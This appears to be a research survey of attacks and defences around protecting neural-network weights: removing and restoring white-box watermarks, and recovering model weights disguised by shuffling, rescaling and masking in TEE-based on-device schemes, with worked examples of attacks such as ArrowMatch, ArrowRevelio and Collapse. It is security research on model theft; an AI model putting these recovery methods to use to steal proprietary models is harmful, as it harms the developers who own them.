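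Li, Wang and Zhu (2021), in *Fostering the Robustness of White-Box Deep Neural Network Watermarks by Neuron Alignment*, tested four watermarking schemes on the image classifiers ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. Shuffling the neurons of the watermarked layers reduced the share of successful checks to 0.0% for every scheme.

To restore the order of the neurons in Li and colleagues' method, the owner optimises 160 inputs before releasing the model, so that each input makes every neuron in the layer output a value close to either 0 or 2.5. Across these inputs, each neuron produces its own sequence of low and high values, which identifies it. The owner later sends the same inputs through a suspicious model and matches each neuron's sequence to the closest one recorded from the original model. The sequences differ in enough places that a neuron can still be recognised if some of its outputs change.

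In a test on shuffled neurons, the optimised inputs identified 98.4% of them, compared with 1.0% for ordinary training images. On ResNet-18, alignment raised the success rate of the watermark checks from zero to between 95% and 99%. With inputs that the owner had also optimised on several modified versions of the model, the rate was 75% to 90% if the thief also trained the model further, and 74% to 84% if the thief removed some of the neurons. Li and colleagues didn't test rescaled neurons, although they suggest normalising the weights first.

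An owner who has kept the original model can compare the weights directly and needs no special inputs. De Sousa Trias and colleagues match neurons to the original by cosine similarity, one layer at a time. They tested this on nine architectures by shuffling the second-to-last layer and then modifying the network in other ways. The method still put every neuron in its original place after further training for up to a tenth of the original training time.

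Adding random noise to the weights was more effective against the method. At the highest noise level, the method placed only about 13% of the neurons in ResNet-50 correctly, but the noise also made the network nearly useless, raising its error rate from 24% to 93%. In DeepLab-v3, a network that labels the parts of street scenes, the same noise level also reduced the share of correctly placed neurons to 13%, but the error measure rose only from 32% to 40%. De Sousa Trias and colleagues found the best match for each neuron separately, which can assign one neuron to two places. Linear assignment would rule that out and might place more neurons correctly.

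Cosine similarity is also unaffected by changes of scale. In one demonstration, De Sousa Trias and colleagues changed the scale of some neurons in an object detector without adjusting the next layer. The detector then failed to detect a pedestrian, although every cosine still equaled one. They therefore also compare the lengths of the weight vectors. A changed length can be harmless if the thief has compensated for it in the next layer, so the owner should check the outgoing weights before correcting it.

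### Copies with added neurons

One-to-one matching fails if the thief adds neurons. *Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation* (Yan, Pan and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that inserts dummy neurons that don't affect the output. Some have only zeros as incoming or outgoing weights. Others come in groups with identical incoming weights and outgoing weights that add up to zero. The attack can also split a real neuron into several that divide its outgoing weight among them. It then rescales and shuffles the neurons to hide the additions. This made nine published watermarking schemes no more reliable than guessing, without training or reducing the model's accuracy. Yan and colleagues could remove the dummy neurons, but they recovered the watermark only when they had the original model.

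Jiang, Yu and colleagues presented CANON, a method that reverses these changes, in *Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!* (March 2026). CANON runs test inputs through the suspect model and groups neurons that switch on and off together and whose outputs always have the same ratio. It then adds each group's outgoing weights, adjusted for these ratios. If the sum is close to zero, the group has no effect and CANON removes it. Otherwise, CANON replaces the group with a single neuron that has the combined outgoing weights. In networks with shortcuts or parallel branches, several later layers may use the same neuron, so CANON makes the corresponding change in all of them.

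Jiang and colleagues tested nine watermarking schemes on four image classifiers. The attacks widened each layer by about a fifth or more, shuffled neurons, and multiplied their scales by random factors between 0.6 and 1.4. Before the attacks, the similarity between the extracted watermark and the true one was at least 0.9 and usually exactly 1. The attacks reduced it to between 0.38 and 0.63, and recovery restored it to its original value in every case. Most recoveries took less than a minute. In tests on unmodified ResNet-18 models, CANON didn't remove any neurons by mistake.

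The perfect score depends on having the original model. After removing the dummy neurons, Jiang and colleagues greedily matched the remaining ones to those of the original, allowing for reordering and positive scaling. They report that without this matching, the similarity stayed between 0.33 and 0.61 for eight of the nine schemes, no better than before the recovery. The ninth, riga21, still reached at least 0.90. Removing dummy neurons restores the network's original size but leaves its neurons in an unknown order, and most watermarks can't be read in that order.

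All the experiments used MNIST images, and the attacks left the networks' functions unchanged. If a thief also trained the model further, the duplicates of a neuron could change in different ways, and their outputs would no longer have the constant ratio that CANON looks for.

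## On-device models protected by shuffled and rescaled weights

Some developers shuffle and rescale the weights of private models that run on users' own devices, to protect them from users, who can copy anything in a device's ordinary memory. The developers keep the correct order and scales in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated part of the processor whose contents the device's owner can't read. A user who copies the weights therefore doesn't know their order or scales, as in the attacks described so far, where this ambiguity is a side effect of how the attacker recovers the weights.

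Running the whole model inside the TEE would hide the weights better, but it is usually too slow. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023) report a slowdown of up to 50 times in *No Privacy Left Outside*. TEEs also have little memory. The development board used in *ShadowNet* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) had 14 MB of TEE memory available for applications, while the image classifier AlexNet takes up 242 MB.

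Multiplying by weight matrices takes most of the computing time, about 99% in the small image classifier MobileNets. Developers therefore give these multiplications to an ordinary graphics processor (GPU), which works with the disguised weights. The trusted execution environment (TEE) corrects the results and applies the activation functions. *MirageNet* (2026) still describes disguising weights this way and keeping the keys in the TEE as the prevailing solution.

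### How the TEE reverses the changes

Papers on this subject write a layer's output as Y = XW, with the inputs in the rows of X, so a neuron's incoming weights form a column of W instead of a row. Let D be a diagonal matrix of secret scale factors and Π a secret permutation matrix. The GPU receives the disguised weights

W′ = WDΠ

and computes XW′ = XWDΠ = YDΠ. The TEE then recovers the correct output as Y = (XW′)Π⁻¹D⁻¹.

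The hidden layer of the example network has the columns (1, 2) and (3, −1). Suppose the developer multiplies them by 0.5 and 3, respectively, and swaps them, so the GPU holds (9, −3) and (0.5, 1). On the input (2, 1), the GPU returns 15 and 2. The TEE divides these by 3 and 0.5, swaps them to get 4 and 5, and adds the biases 0 and 1. This gives the correct hidden values, 4 and 6.

In an ordinary equivalent network, the next layer's weights would cancel the shuffling and rescaling. Here the TEE cancels both before it applies the activation function, so the scale factors can even be negative.

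The correction takes little computation. If a layer has n inputs and n outputs and processes l words or image patches, the GPU performs about n²l multiplications. The TEE needs only one division for each of the nl output values, and reordering them takes no arithmetic. In a small language model with n = 768, the TEE therefore does 1/768 as much arithmetic as the GPU.

In practice, the saving is smaller because data has to move back and forth. *Amulet* (2025) cites a 14-fold slowdown for Slalom, an early system that uses the GPU without disguising the weights. In *Game of Arrows*, presented in August 2025, Wang, Dong and colleagues timed GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, on a desktop computer. Each input took 23.3 seconds entirely inside the TEE, 6.0 seconds with the ShadowNet scheme, and 4.3 seconds with Slalom.

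Some systems also hide the values that pass between the TEE and the GPU. Otherwise, the device's owner could compare the 15 and 2 that leave the GPU with the 4 and 6 that return for the next layer, and work out the order and scales after a few inputs. The TEE adds a random mask M to a layer's input, the GPU computes (X + M)W′, and the TEE subtracts MW′, obtained in advance. The TEE must use a new mask each time, which adds considerable overhead.

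### SOTER, ShadowNet and TransLinkGuard

SOTER (Shen, Qi and colleagues, 2022) uses the simplest disguise. It multiplies all of a layer's weights by one secret number and divides the output by the same number, without reordering any neurons. It also keeps some layers, typically 20%, entirely in the TEE.

ShadowNet protects image classifiers built from convolutional layers, where each column of W corresponds to a filter. It multiplies each filter by its own random factor, adds a random filter as a mask, and shuffles the result. The shuffled list also includes the masks, so the GPU computes their contribution and the TEE can subtract it. Including them enlarges the layer, in one example from 64 filters to 76. The TEE restores the true order after every convolution, so each layer's permutation is independent. For depthwise convolutions, where each filter processes only one channel, ShadowNet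 shuffles the input channels together with the filters.

On the development board, ShadowNet increased the time to classify an image by 61% to 221%. The relative increase was largest for ResNet-44, which has to switch between the TEE and the rest of the device 44 times per image.

TransLinkGuard, by Li, Xie and colleagues (2024), protects transformers, the architecture that most language models use. A transformer represents each word or word fragment as a list of d hidden values. Every layer has an attention block, which combines information from different words, and a feed-forward network. Both add their output to each list.

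TransLinkGuard gives each layer i a secret order πᵢ for these hidden values and rearranges the layer's weights to match. For Wq, one of three matrices at the entrance of the attention block, the rearranged version is Wq′ = πᵢᵀWq. If the hidden values x arrive in the secret order, the two permutations cancel:

(xπᵢ)Wq′ = xπᵢπᵢᵀWq = xWq.

The block's output matrix, Wo, becomes Woπᵢ, so the block's output is in the same secret order as the hidden values and can be added to them. At the end of the layer, the TEE reorders the values from πᵢ to πᵢ₊₁, the order used by the next layer's weights. Without the TEE, a thief who copies the weights passes values to each new layer in the wrong order.

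The last column of the table shows the share of arithmetic operations that the TEE performs when protecting LLaMA2-7B, a language model with about 7 billion parameters. Li and colleagues calculated these figures after adapting the other two systems to transformers.

| System | What it disguises | Are neighbouring orders linked? | Work in the TEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOTER | One scale per layer | No, the order never changes | 21.4% |
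| ShadowNet | Each filter's position and scale, with added masks | No, each layer has its own order | 26.9% |
| TransLinkGuard | The order of the hidden values | Yes, one layer's output order is the next layer's input order | 0.01% |

Wang and colleagues also list CoreGuard, a later system that uses the same order for every layer, so an attacker who recovers that order once has it for the whole model.

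### Why the disguise seemed secure

Li and colleagues argue that an attacker can't guess the order of a layer's d hidden values, because the chance of guessing correctly is 1/d!, and d is 4,096 in LLaMA. They also tested an attacker who copies the shuffled weights and trains them on a small amount of data. On average, this attacker's model was only 1.01 times as accurate as one built without access to the weights. A second attacker tried to replace the TEE's step by retraining part of each layer, and gained little. Neither attacker tried to align the weights with those of another model.

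Sun and colleagues prove that someone who sees only ShadowNet's disguised filters can't tell which of the many possible sets of original filters is the real one. The proof assumes these sets are all equally likely, but an attacker who already knows roughly what the weights look like can rule out nearly all of the sets.

Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so developers usually start from a publicly available pretrained checkpoint and fine-tune it on their own data. An attacker can often work out which checkpoint the developer used and download it. The attacker can then match each shuffled weight vector to its closest counterpart in the public checkpoint instead of guessing the original order.

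### The attack on ShadowNet

Zhang and colleagues first removed ShadowNet's masks, then used a public model to undo the rest of the disguise. The GPU's list of filters also contains the masks, so subtracting the right pairs cancels them. Suppose two private filters are (1, 2) and (3, −1), and both have the mask (200, −150). The GPU then holds (201, −148), (203, −151) and (200, −150) in an unknown order. Subtracting the mask from the other two gives the private filters. Subtracting one masked filter from the other gives (−2, 3) or its negative, which the attacker discards. If two filters have different masks, their difference is still large, so the attacker can tell that the masks have not cancelled.

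Zhang and colleagues then matched each recovered filter to the nearest filter in the same layer of the public model. This put more than 95% of the filters back in their original positions. Finally, they trained the recovered model on labels they had obtained from the target.

Tests of the attack covered three image classifiers, each with four datasets. In 10 of the 12 cases, the stolen model's accuracy was within five percentage points of the accuracy an attacker could get from the unprotected weights. For AlexNet on CIFAR-10, the stolen model reached 83.6%, compared with 83.7% without protection and 24.4% for an attacker who saw only labels. The two exceptions were also AlexNet models. On STL10, the stolen model reached only 36.0%, compared with 76.6% without protection.

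Zhang and colleagues describe a version of ShadowNet that uses masks and shuffling but no random scale factors. They compared filters by ordinary distance, which depends on length, so if a filter is scaled to ten times its original length, the nearest public filter may be the wrong one. When filters are also scaled, an attacker has to compare their directions instead.

### Fine-tuning barely changes a neuron's direction

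Shuffling the columns or multiplying them by positive numbers doesn't change any column's direction. Wang and colleagues argue that any disguise that does change directions would require the TEE to perform a step beyond correcting each output value separately. Their own defence, ArrowCloak, adds such a step.

Fine-tuning changes the directions of the columns only slightly. Wang and colleagues compared the columns of fine-tuned models with those of the public checkpoints, using three models and four datasets. They measured cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The table also shows the angle corresponding to each average distance.

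| Public column | Average cosine distance from the private column | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| The one it was trained from | 0.0006 | 2° |
| The next closest | 0.7999 | 78° |
| Another one at random | 0.9951 | 90° |

The gap is so large because each column has hundreds of entries, and two unrelated directions in a space with that many dimensions are usually almost perpendicular. A private column is so easy to recognise for this reason, even after thousands of small changes. Wang and colleagues say the changes are small because fine-tuning reuses what the public model has already learned.

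### How ArrowMatch recovers the weights

Their attack, ArrowMatch, has two stages. For each disguised column, the attacker first finds the public column with the smallest cosine distance and moves the disguised column to that position. The attacker then multiplies it by

(length of the public column) / (length of the disguised column),

and trains the resulting model briefly on labelled data. In the experiments, the attacker had less than 1% as much data as the developer had used for fine-tuning.

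Suppose the public checkpoint of the example network has the columns (1, 2.1) and (3.1, −1), and fine-tuning changed them to (1, 2) and (3, −1). The attacker sees the disguised columns (9, −3) and (0.5, 1).

| Disguised column | Cosine with (1, 2.1) | Cosine with (3.1, −1) | Estimated column | True column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (9, −3) | 0.12 | 1.00 | (3.09, −1.03) | (3, −1) |
| (0.5, 1) | 1.00 | 0.15 | (1.04, 2.08) | (1, 2) |

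The estimated columns have exactly the right directions because these come from the private model. The attacker takes only the positions and lengths from the public one. The remaining error is one scale factor per column, here off by 3% or 4%, which a little training can correct. Uncorrected, it would affect the output, because the disguised layers don't compensate for one another's scales as the layers of an ordinary extracted network do.

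A negative scale factor reverses a column's direction, which the formula for the length doesn't account for. The attacker could handle this by finding the cosine with the largest absolute value and taking the sign from the public column.

ArrowMatch matches each disguised column to its closest public column separately instead of using linear assignment. The closest column is so much closer than the next that the two methods should rarely give different matches.

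The attacker also doesn't need to match the layers in sequence. With ShadowNet, the TEE passes each layer its inputs in the true order, so the entries of each column already line up with those in the public checkpoint. TransLinkGuard shuffles only one side of each matrix. For Wq, the shuffle moves whole rows, so the attacker compares rows instead of columns, and the entries within each row are in the right order. Several matrices in the layer also share the same secret order, so the attacker has more than one chance to find it.

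### Shuffled weights are worse than none

Wang and colleagues tested ArrowMatch on three language models (BERT-Base, GPT2-Base and GPT-2 XL) and an image classifier, ViT-Base. They protected each model with five schemes. ArrowMatch found the correct position for at least 99.98% of the columns in ViT-Base and for all of them in BERT-Base and GPT2-Base. After training, the column lengths were more than 98% accurate.

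The experiments also included an attacker who copies the disguised weights without aligning them, then trains the model on the same small dataset. The table shows some of the results for TransLinkGuard, which only reorders the weights. The tasks are recognising 100 kinds of objects (CIFAR-100), judging whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), deciding whether a passage answers a question (QNLI), and telling positive from negative film reviews (SST-2).

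| Model and task | Shuffled weights, no alignment | ArrowMatch | Unprotected weights | No access to weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base, CIFAR-100 | 5.4% | 89.9% | 92.8% | 44.1% |
| GPT2-Base, MNLI | 34.0% | 81.2% | 81.2% | 42.6% |
| BERT-Base, QNLI | 49.4% | 90.9% | 90.6% | 70.6% |
| GPT-2 XL, SST-2 | 50.9% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 67.0% |

Without alignment, the copied model does little better than guessing, which would be right about a third of the time on MNLI and half the time on QNLI and SST-2. The attacker has every number from the private matrices, but the misplaced weights are such a bad starting point for training that the attacker does worse than someone who has none of them. This was true in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task with TransLinkGuard. In the other two, both attackers scored close to 50% on tasks with two possible answers.

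Averaged over all five schemes, naive reuse gave 0.64 times the accuracy of an attack without access to the weights. ArrowMatch gave 1.67 times this baseline accuracy, almost matching the 1.70 times from unprotected weights. ArrowMatch did better than naive reuse mainly because of alignment, since both attackers had the same disguised weights and trained on equally small datasets, although only ArrowMatch used the public checkpoint.

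Wrong scales can apparently harm accuracy as much as a wrong order. SOTER leaves the neurons in their original order, yet naively reusing its weights gave only 0.62 times the accuracy of an attack without access to them. SOTER provides a less clean test than TransLinkGuard because it also withholds a fifth of the layers.

ArrowMatch didn't always match the unprotected result. On Food-101, a collection of food photographs, it reached 85.6% against TransLinkGuard, compared with 91.5% for the unprotected weights. The recovered lengths were also least accurate for this dataset, at about 98.2%.

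One of the five schemes, TSQP, trains the private model to be less similar to the public checkpoint before rescaling its weights. ArrowMatch still achieved 1.64 times the accuracy of an attack without the weights. According to Wang and colleagues, the developer can't make the two models much less similar without reducing the private model's accuracy.

The attack also works on models fine-tuned with LoRA, a method that keeps the public weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. Against the same five schemes, it was 1.66 to 1.70 times as accurate as an attack without the weights, compared with 1.75 times when the weights were unprotected.

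### One recovered order leads to the next

*Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, February 2026) describes an attack that needs no public checkpoint. It exploits the masks that hide the values sent to the GPU.

TransLinkGuard needs a new mask for every computation, and the TEE must account for that mask's effect on the GPU's result. Calculating this effect during use requires the large matrix product that the system was meant to avoid. Saini and colleagues measured the delay on LLaMA-3 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. The first word fragment of an answer took 187 seconds to appear with new masks, but 3.6 seconds when the TEE instead combined a small set of stored masks in random proportions.

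The faster method is insecure because every combination of, say, ten stored masks lies in the same ten-dimensional space. The attacker controls everything outside the TEE and can send the TEE all-zero inputs, so that it returns only masks. A little over ten such queries reveal the whole space, and the attacker can then filter the masks out of any later result. The attacker then sends inputs with a single non-zero entry to see where the TEE moves it. One query per position recovers the complete order.

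The attacker can then work through the model layer by layer, because each layer's output order is the order that the next layer's weights expect. The order of the first layer's hidden values is visible at the model's input. Once the attacker has found the first layer's output order, they can recover the second layer's attention block and the first part of its feed-forward network. They still have to find the order used inside the rest of that network and the second layer's output order, which they can use to start on the third layer.

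Recovering one layer's order took about 6 minutes for LLaMA-3 8B and 101 minutes for a model with 405 billion parameters. At about 6 minutes each, LLaMA-3 8B's 32 layers would take at least three hours. The reconstructed model correctly answered 82.34% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, the same share as the original. It also generated 240 tokens per second instead of 18, because it no longer needed the TEE.

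Saini and colleagues attacked their own simulation of a TransLinkGuard-like system that stores its masks. The attack doesn't work if the TEE uses each mask only once. Li and colleagues suggest that the model's provider could calculate the masks' effects in advance, but the device would then need a constant supply of new masks. Storing more masks to combine, or using a random subset each time, only slows the attack.

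### When there is no public checkpoint

If the developer trained the model from scratch, ArrowMatch has nothing to compare the private weights with. Another model of the same architecture won't work, because independently trained networks don't have matching neurons the way a fine-tuned model and its checkpoint do. Wang and colleagues accept that shuffling and rescaling may be good enough in this case, but they didn't test this.

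An attacker without the public model would still learn a great deal. Zhang and colleagues removed ShadowNet's masks without using the public model, which they needed only to find the positions of the filters. Without it, the attacker would have the filters but not their order or, in the full version of ShadowNet, their scales. The attacker would learn more from SOTER, which preserves the order and all the relative sizes within a layer, so only one number is missing for each layer outside the TEE. With TransLinkGuard, the attacker would have every weight at its true size but would not know the order of any layer's inputs unless the TEE reuses its masks.

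## Hiding the direction of each weight vector

ArrowMatch recovers shuffled and rescaled weights because neither operation changes a column's direction. A better obfuscation method has to change the directions in a way that the TEE can undo with little computation. Adding a random matrix R to the weights W hides the directions but requires too much computation to undo. The GPU returns XW + XR, and the TEE has to calculate XR to subtract it, which is as much work as calculating XW.

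Wang and colleagues proposed a mask that requires less computation, ArrowCloak, in the same paper as ArrowMatch. ArrowCloak adds a different multiple of one secret vector to each column, so the TEE only has to multiply the inputs by that vector.

### ArrowCloak's mask

The developer first combines the private columns w₁, …, wₙ into a mask vector v = k₁w₁ + … + kₙwₙ, using secret random coefficients. Column i then becomes pᵢwᵢ + qᵢv, where the scale pᵢ and the multiple qᵢ are also secret. Finally, the developer shuffles the columns. The GPU receives

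W′ = (WD + vqᵀ)Π,

where D has the scales on its diagonal, q lists the multiples, and Π is the permutation.

Suppose a layer has three columns with three entries each, and every kᵢ is 1. The mask vector is then (0, 0, 4).

| Private column | Scale | Multiple of v | Disguised column |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 1) | 1 | 5 | (2, 0, 21) |
| (−1, 2, 1) | 2 | 8 | (−2, 4, 34) |
| (−1, −2, 2) | 3 | −9 | (−3, −6, −30) |

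The TEE recovers the correct output as

XW = (XW′Π⁻¹ − (Xv)qᵀ)D⁻¹.

For the input (1, 2, 1), the TEE puts the GPU's results in the right order, which gives 23, 40 and −45. It multiplies the input by v to get 4, then subtracts 5·4, 8·4 and −9·4 from these results, leaving 3, 8 and −9. Finally, it divides by the scales to get 3, 4 and −3, the outputs of the private columns.

Calculating Xv for l words takes nl multiplications, compared with n²l for XW. On GPT-2 XL, each input took 6.4 seconds with ArrowCloak, slightly longer than with ShadowNet. Restoring the outputs took about 41% of ArrowCloak's running time, while the GPU's calculations took 16%.

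ArrowCloak's mask stopped ArrowMatch almost completely. The average cosine distance between a disguised column and its public counterpart rose from at most 0.0013 to about 0.90, an angle of about 84 degrees. Over 12 combinations of model and task, ArrowMatch was on average 1.10 times as accurate as an attack without access to the weights, compared with 1.65 times against the best earlier scheme. On GPT-2 XL it was less accurate than the attack without the weights, at 60.2% against 67.0%. The tests didn't include an attack designed for the new mask.

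### The argument from Learning with Errors

Wang and colleagues also argued that recovering the weights is as hard as Learning with Errors (LWE), a problem on which much of lattice-based cryptography relies. In LWE, the attacker knows a matrix A of random whole numbers and a matrix

B = AS + E mod u,

where S is secret, E contains small random errors, and "mod u" means keeping only the remainder after division by a large prime u. Without the errors, the attacker could find S by solving linear equations. With suitable errors, cryptographers believe that the problem is hard.

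The disguised weights can be written as W′ = WM, where M = (D + kqᵀ)Π is a secret matrix and k lists the coefficients of the mask vector. If W₀ stands for the public checkpoint's weights, it follows that

W₀ = W′M⁻¹ + (W₀ − W).

This has the same form as LWE, with W₀ as B, W′ as A, M⁻¹ as S, and the changes from fine-tuning as the errors. Wang and colleagues rounded all the matrices to whole numbers, then tested whether the errors followed a normal distribution and had a standard deviation above 2√n, or about 55 for n = 768.

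*Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, August 2026) showed that this argument fails. To prove that breaking ArrowCloak is at least as hard as solving LWE, one has to turn any LWE problem into an ArrowCloak problem, so that a method for breaking ArrowCloak would also solve LWE. Wang and colleagues instead rewrote ArrowCloak to look like LWE. At best, this would show that a method for solving LWE also breaks ArrowCloak, but there could still be an easier way to break it.

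The rounded numbers also don't satisfy the LWE equation. The rounding step first multiplies each matrix by a large factor, so a product of two rounded matrices contains that factor twice, while the other terms contain it once. With a factor of 16, 0.5 · 0.25 = 0.125 becomes 8 · 4 = 2, which is false. Taking remainders doesn't correct the mismatch.

LWE also requires A to be uniformly random and E to be independent of it, but in ArrowCloak both depend on the private weights. Wang and colleagues tested only the distribution of the errors. Liu and colleagues repeated their test, which checks whether the errors are normally distributed, on more models. The rounded errors passed in all 73 layers of a BERT model, but in only one of 48 layers of an image classifier and none of the 256 layers of two image generators.

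Chiang and colleagues had already criticised the LWE argument in *MOSAIC*, released in July 2026, but they did not show how to recover any weights. The scheme could therefore still have been secure, even if the argument was wrong. Liu and colleagues also present a working attack, ArrowRevelio.

### Finding the shared direction

The mask hides each column's direction, but it moves all the columns along the same line, which makes that line easy to find. The mask vector is a weighted sum of the private columns, so its squared length grows at least in proportion to n unless the terms largely cancel out. Each of the n disguised columns contains a multiple of this vector. The sum of the squared entries that come from the mask therefore grows at least as fast as n², while the corresponding sum for the private weights grows only in proportion to n.

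To find the line, the attacker subtracts the average column from every disguised column and computes the singular value decomposition of the resulting matrix. The leading left singular vector is the direction in which the columns vary most, which is almost exactly the direction of v. Shuffling the columns does not affect this direction, because their variation does not depend on their order.

Liu and colleagues prove a limit on the error. If θ is the angle between the estimated direction and the true one,

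sin²θ ≤ 2δ/λ,

where λ measures the strength of the mask, and δ measures the effect of everything else in the matrix. In the layers of three classifiers, δ/λ was never more than 0.00059, so the angle could be at most about 2 degrees. The largest measured angle was 0.032 degrees.

The attacker then subtracts the component along this direction from every disguised and public column. If the estimate is exact, this removes the mask completely and leaves a scaled version of the private column's remainder. That remainder is nearly parallel to the corresponding public column's remainder, so the attacker can compare directions again.

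In the example, the mask lies along the third axis. An estimate of its direction from only three columns would be about 9 degrees off, so the example assumes that the attacker knows the exact direction. Removing it means ignoring the third entry. The public columns are (2, 0.2, 1), (−1.1, 2, 0.8) and (−1, −2.1, 2), in the same order as the private ones. Each cell below gives the cosine before and after removing the mask direction.

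| Disguised column | Public column 1 | Public column 2 | Public column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−2, 4, 34) | 0.40, then −0.36 | 0.45, then 1.00 | 0.59, then −0.62 |
| (−3, −6, −30) | −0.54, then −0.53 | −0.44, then −0.57 | −0.47, then 1.00 |
| (2, 0, 21) | 0.53, then 1.00 | 0.29, then −0.48 | 0.62, then −0.43 |

Before the removal, the closest public column is the wrong match for every row, and even linear assignment gets two of the three pairs wrong. Afterwards, each row has a single cosine close to 1, and these cosines give the correct order. ArrowRevelio uses linear assignment for this step.

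### Recovering the scale and the weights

Once a disguised column has a partner, the attacker looks for a scale p and a mask amount b for which

disguised column ≈ p · (public column) + b · (mask direction).

For (−2, 4, 34), least squares gives p ≈ 1.96 and b ≈ 32.4, while the true values are 2 and 32. Subtracting the estimated mask and dividing by the estimated p gives (−1.02, 2.04, 0.80). The private column is (−1, 2, 1).

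The first two entries have exactly the right ratio because they come from the private weights. The third entry is 0.80, the same as in the public column, because the fit treats any difference along the mask direction as part of the mask. ArrowRevelio therefore replaces whatever fine-tuning changed along that direction with the public value. In a real column with 768 entries, this affects only one dimension.

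### Six models without a single query

Liu and colleagues tested the attack on six combinations of model and task, using the random distributions from ArrowCloak's released code. The attack correctly matched between 99.92% and 100% of the columns. The table gives the results for the three classifiers, and its last column shows how often the reconstructed model predicted the same class as the private one.

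| Model and task | Columns matched | Private model's accuracy | Reconstructed model's accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, CIFAR-100 | 99.95% | 92.37% | 90.78% | 94.39% |
| BERT-Base, SST-2 | 100% | 91.63% | 91.86% | 99.54% |
| GPT-2, SST-2 | 100% | 90.83% | 91.06% | 97.94% |

A model that outlines polyps in medical images agreed with its reconstruction on 98.35% of its output. The other two models were fine-tuned versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.1. One generates emojis, and its reconstruction produced the same main subjects from the same prompts, but with different accessories, backgrounds and outlines.

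The attack took 11.5 seconds on BERT-Base. Unlike ArrowMatch, it needs no labelled data and no queries to the private model. It succeeded regardless of how the errors in the LWE argument were distributed. It recovered the BERT model almost perfectly, even though the model passed all of Wang and colleagues' tests. Liu and colleagues also matched 99.91% of the columns in an image classifier they had constructed so that its differences from the public checkpoint were normally distributed.

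The attacker needs the right public checkpoint. With an independently trained GPT-2 checkpoint, only 0.09% of the columns matched correctly, and the reconstructed model's accuracy on SST-2 was 51.83%, barely better than guessing. The attacker can recognise a wrong checkpoint by comparing each column's highest cosine similarity with its second highest. The average gap was 0.80 for the right checkpoint and 0.009 for the wrong one.

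### Correct alignment without usable weights

An obvious improvement is to use more than one mask vector. A rank-r mask uses r vectors and gives each column its own combination of them. Liu and colleagues tested this on BERT-Base with SST-2, where the columns have 768 dimensions. The attacker didn't know r but found it correctly every time from a sharp drop in the singular values.

| Mask vectors | Columns matched | Agreement with the private model | TEE's extra work, relative to doing all the multiplications itself |
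|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 100% | 95.53% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 100% | 90.02% | 25% |
| 256 | 100% | 74.43% | 50% |
| 512 | 99.98% | 48.05% | 100% |

With 512 mask vectors, the attacker still finds almost every column's position, but the reconstructed model agrees with the private one no more often than a coin toss would. The 256 dimensions outside the mask hold enough information to tell the columns apart, which is all that matching requires. But the attacker loses the changes from fine-tuning in the 512 dimensions that the mask covers, and needs those changes to reproduce the model's behaviour. A nearly perfect alignment score therefore doesn't show that an attacker has recovered useful weights.

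This defence is not practical, as the last column shows. The TEE's extra work grows in proportion to r, and a mask large enough to make the reconstructed model useless takes as much arithmetic to remove as running all the protected multiplications inside the TEE. Smaller masks take less work to remove but leave the attacker with a fairly accurate copy. The experiment may also overestimate the protection because, unlike ArrowMatch, its attacker didn't train the reconstructed model on any labelled data.

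### New masks give the attacker more to compare

*LoRO* (Xiong, Sun and colleagues, 2025) also uses low-rank masks. It multiplies two thin matrices to produce a mask that changes every weight, and reuses a few of these matrices across all layers. The shared matrices take tens of megabytes of secure memory, whereas separate masks for each layer would take gigabytes. The paper reports that LoRO slowed the models by a factor of 1.49 on average, compared with 112 when they ran entirely inside the TEE.

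Zhou, Li and colleagues showed in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (September 2026) that LoRO, ArrowCloak and several earlier schemes all combine some of the four operations in the table. Each operation leaves part of the column's direction exposed.

| Operation | What it hides | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation Π | A column's position | Its whole direction |
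| Scaling D | A column's length | Its whole direction |
| Sparse mask S | A small share of the entries | All other entries |
| Low-rank mask L | The part of a column in r dimensions | The part in all other dimensions |

Any efficient combination of these operations, in any order and with any number of repetitions, can be written as

W′ = (W + S + L)DΠ.

For example, shuffling twice is the same as shuffling once in a different order, and the sum of two low-rank masks is another low-rank mask. An attack on this general form therefore works on the whole family.

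Collapse, an attack by Zhou and colleagues, exploits the common precaution of periodically replacing the secret scales, order and low-rank mask. Each replacement gives the attacker another disguised version of the same private weights.

The attacker first aligns these versions with one another by counting independent directions, without using the public checkpoint. Suppose the masks have rank 2, and the attacker takes 32 columns from each of two versions. If both sets come from the same 32 private columns, the 64 disguised columns span 32 + 2 + 2 = 36 dimensions, because each version's mask adds two. If one column in the second set comes from a different private column, they span 37. The attacker swaps columns until the number falls to 36, then pairs them by removing one column from each set. The remaining columns match perfectly only if the two removed columns come from the same private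 column. The attacker adds the rest of the layer's columns one pair at a time in the same way.

Having several versions also solves the problem that limited ArrowRevelio. Different masks cover different dimensions, so an entry hidden in one version may be visible in another. Suppose the private column is (−1, 2, 1), and two versions show (−2, 4, ?) and (?, 6, 3), where ? marks a hidden entry. The second entry is visible in both, and it shows that the scales differ by a factor of 6/4 = 1.5. The missing third entry in the first version is therefore 3/1.5 = 2, which gives the attacker (−2, 4, 2), twice the private column. The actual attack needs four versions, because it has to compare them in pairs to find which dimensions the masks cover. For masks of rank r, the calculation also needs at least 6r dimensions, so with columns of 768 entries it works only up to rank 128.

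The attacker then uses the public checkpoint for the first time, to find the columns' true positions and approximate lengths and to replace entries that the sparse mask has probably changed. Finally, the attacker trains the model on at most 1% as much data as the developer had.

Zhou and colleagues tested Collapse on ten combinations of model and task, with models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. The stolen models averaged 90.6% accuracy against LoRO, 90.3% against ArrowCloak and 90.0% against all four operations together. An attacker with the unprotected weights reached 91.1%, and one with no access to them reached 62.5%. Each figure comes from a single run per combination.

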